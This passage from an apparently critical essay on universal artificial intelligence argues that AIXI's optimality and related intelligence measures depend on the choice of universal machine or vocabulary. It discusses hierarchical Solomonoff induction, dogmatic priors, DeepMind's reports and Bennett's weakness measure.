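Another way to avoid favouring one machine is to average over all of them. A participant in the 2015 discussion suggested a prior over priors, based on short Lisp programs, and expected a little evidence to correct any unreasonable starting point. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* develops this idea mathematically for prediction. It uses a hyperprior, which assigns a weight to every universal machine, and predicts with the weighted average of the machines' mixtures.

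The main theorem is that these averages are exactly the universal mixtures, so averaging adds no new priors and excludes none. Even a dogmatic prior is an average over all machines with suitable weights. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's method depends on the machine. It also concludes that, in the search for natural machines, any class of priors with better properties has to restrict the weights, because arbitrary weights produce every universal mixture.

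To see what averaging can do for an agent, suppose one machine enforces always pulling the left arm of a slot machine, and another enforces always pulling the right arm. Under the old mixture, always pulling left is worth 0.2 per step and always pulling right 0.9. Each machine uses the original dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, so it multiplies the value of the policy it forbids by 1/11.

| Weight of the left machine | Weight of the right machine | Value of always left | Value of always right |
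|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.491 |

With equal weights, the threats reduce both values by the same factor, so the agent chooses the better arm. But it still chooses the worse arm if the left machine has nine-tenths of the weight. Averaging helps here only if the hyperprior is fair to both arms, and the theorem gives no way to tell which hyperpriors are fair.

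For prediction, data can correct the weights. The paper describes how to update the hyperprior on a set of sequences, much as developers train a model. If one machine gives each new sequence twice the probability that another does, ten sequences are enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. However large the data set, the total excess error in bits is at most −log₂ of the weight the hyperprior gives to the true source.

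This correction does not work when a dogmatic agent obeys, because obeying produces no evidence for or against the threat. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a little evidence will be enough for predictors, but not for agents that can avoid the evidence.

### AIXI as a standard in recent work

*From AGI to ASI*, a recent Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, still presents AIXI as an ideal. It places AIXI at the upper end of a continuum of machine intelligence, above human-level AI and superintelligence, with more powerful systems approximating AIXI from below. The report says that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles.

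Those principles support halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length, but they do not determine which machine measures the length. Leike and Hutter's results are consistent with the report's precise claim that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. They conflict only with the further idea that there is one upper bound, since each machine has its own.

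The report notes that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can run another's programs with only a constant increase in program length. That is a good reason to disregard the choice for predictors but not for agents, and the report adds that the choice may matter in practice. It also suggests that, if critics object that an average over all computable worlds is not what matters for systems in our world, a different machine could give more weight to the relevant worlds without excluding the rest.

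As a remedy, the report proposes collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor or agent on it. Such data would correct many false expectations about the world, but they would refute a dogmatic threat only if they included departures that the threat covers. A million records of people pressing buttons and doing well are equally consistent with an environment that punishes only the agent's own presses. An ordinary machine might give this environment negligible weight, but the training would not remove the large weight that a dogmatic machine gives it.

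Google DeepMind's published abstract for the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and describes it as an agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments. This description is true by definition if "optimally" means with the highest expected reward under AIXI's own prior. But Orseau's theorem shows that it is false, whichever universal Turing machine is used, if "optimally" means that AIXI's value approaches the best possible value in every computable environment.

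*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses a different weakness, which is that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. The agents in this theory consider whole universes that contain them. They also predict their own actions, so they can take into account that similar agents tend to act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents can therefore expect each other to make the same choice, and both can do better by cooperating.

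A preference for short programs supports this reasoning, since a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that a universal prior always implies some statistical connection between the agent's policy and its environment, but the initial strength of that connection depends on the machine. The paper suggests that its agents could set a gold standard for learning among other agents, though a dogmatic agent can also meet the condition in the paper's convergence theorem.

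### Measuring intelligence without a universal machine

Leike and Hutter proposed looking for better machines. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) concludes more radically that the concept of intelligent software is flawed. A program does nothing until some hardware or interpreter runs it, so its performance depends on what runs it as well as on the program itself. Bennett calls the habit of judging the program alone "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. His main example is AIXI, because an agent that is optimal under one interpreter may do badly under another.

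Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal whichever universal machine is used, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine. Bennett misdescribes this result in writing that AIXI's Pareto optimality turned out to be a matter of interpretation. Bennett's argument fits the Legg–Hutter score better, since that score does depend on the machine.

Bennett replaces program length with a measure called weakness. It applies within an abstraction layer, a finite vocabulary of statements about some part of the world, such as the states of a particular computer. A policy is a set of these statements, and its weakness is the number of ways to add more statements to it without contradiction. When several policies fit the known examples, an agent should choose the weakest, because it rules out the least. Bennett argues that no other measure lets an agent learn more efficiently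 from examples if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely.

This doesn't refer to a universal machine, but the result depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary contains only two statements, A and B, which can be true together. A policy consisting of A has two extensions, A alone and A with B, and a policy consisting of B also has two. Now add a statement C that is compatible with A but not with B. The first policy gains a third extension, A with C, while the second still has two, so A is now weaker. If C were compatible with B but not with A, B would be weaker.

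Bennett accepts part of this dependence. His upper bound on intelligence applies to a fixed abstraction layer, and he treats the layer itself as a limit on what an agent can achieve. A physical computer also constrains the vocabulary, while nothing comparable constrains the choice of a universal machine. But someone still has to decide which statements about the computer to include, and assuming that all tasks are equally likely gives different results for different vocabularies.
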